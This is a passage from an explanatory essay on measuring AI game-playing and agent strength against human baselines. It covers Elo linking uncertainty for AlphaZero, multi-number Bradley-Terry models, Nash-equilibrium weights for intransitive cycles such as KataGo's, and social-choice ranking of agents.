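| Pachi, more search | 3,419 |
| Pachi, less search | 3,813 |

The ratings range from about the level of the 300th-best player in the world to almost that of the best. Their average is 3,469. Leaving out GnuGo raises it to 3,616, and leaving out the weaker Pachi setting lowers it to 3,297, so one anchor can move the link by more than 170 points. This spread could arise even if the programs don't form a cycle. AlphaZero was 1,230 to 2,099 points stronger than the anchors, and a small error in the shape of the Elo curve becomes large over such distances. The anchors' human ranks were also rough. Whatever the cause, the link is too uncertain to show whether AlphaZero was better than the best human players.

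### Alternatives to a single scale

If a link fails these tests, one option is to give each contestant more than one number. In Bertrand and colleagues' simplest version, each has a strength u and a consistency v. When a consistent order exists, the model can be written as

P(i beats j) = σ(vᵢ × vⱼ × (uᵢ − uⱼ))

A contestant with a high v reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while one with a low v gets results closer to 50% against everyone. A low v can describe Hazel in the consistent order, who beats both opponents only narrowly. A more general form of the model can also represent cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) presents an alternative that allows intransitivity within the Bradley-Terry framework.

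Linking is harder when each contestant has more than one rating number. Two unconnected pools with Elo ratings in the same unit can be linked with one offset. Bertrand and colleagues give each contestant two numbers, which can be adjusted in many ways without changing any prediction inside a pool. Specifying one of these adjustments takes three numbers, so a link needs at least three bridge pairings, and more to test it. The human baseline also becomes a pair of numbers, and whether an AI model is above it can depend on the opponent.

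Game theory can rank contestants without assuming a consistent order. In one such game, two people each secretly pick a contestant, and the two contestants then meet. The *Nash equilibrium* is a mixture of picks that no single pick can beat on average. For the cycle of Hazel, Ivy and Juniper, the mixture is one third Hazel, one sixth Ivy and one half Juniper. Juniper gets the most weight, although Hazel ranked first in the Bradley-Terry fit. Adding copies of Ivy would not change the weights of the other two, because the copies would share Ivy's one-sixth weight.

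However, the weights don't measure distance. In the consistent order, Hazel gets all the weight, while Ivy and Juniper both get zero even though Ivy beats Juniper 95% of the time. In the Go cycle, KataGo, the specialist and the amateur would each get about a third. Readers can't work out how often a person would beat KataGo from a human baseline of one third.

Voting rules are another option. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* proposes ranking AI agents with methods designed for elections. Each task or judge can act as a voter who ranks the contestants, which can include human work. The result is easy to understand; for example, the human work might place fourth among ten entries. But ranks don't show how far apart entries are, so they can't be converted into win rates. They can also change when new models join, and different voting rules can resolve the same cycle differently.

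None of these methods produces the single number that makes a human baseline convenient. An evaluator can keep more information by publishing the direct results against each kind of opponent. For KataGo, these would be separate win rates against ordinary players, people who have studied its weaknesses, and the best specialist found so far.
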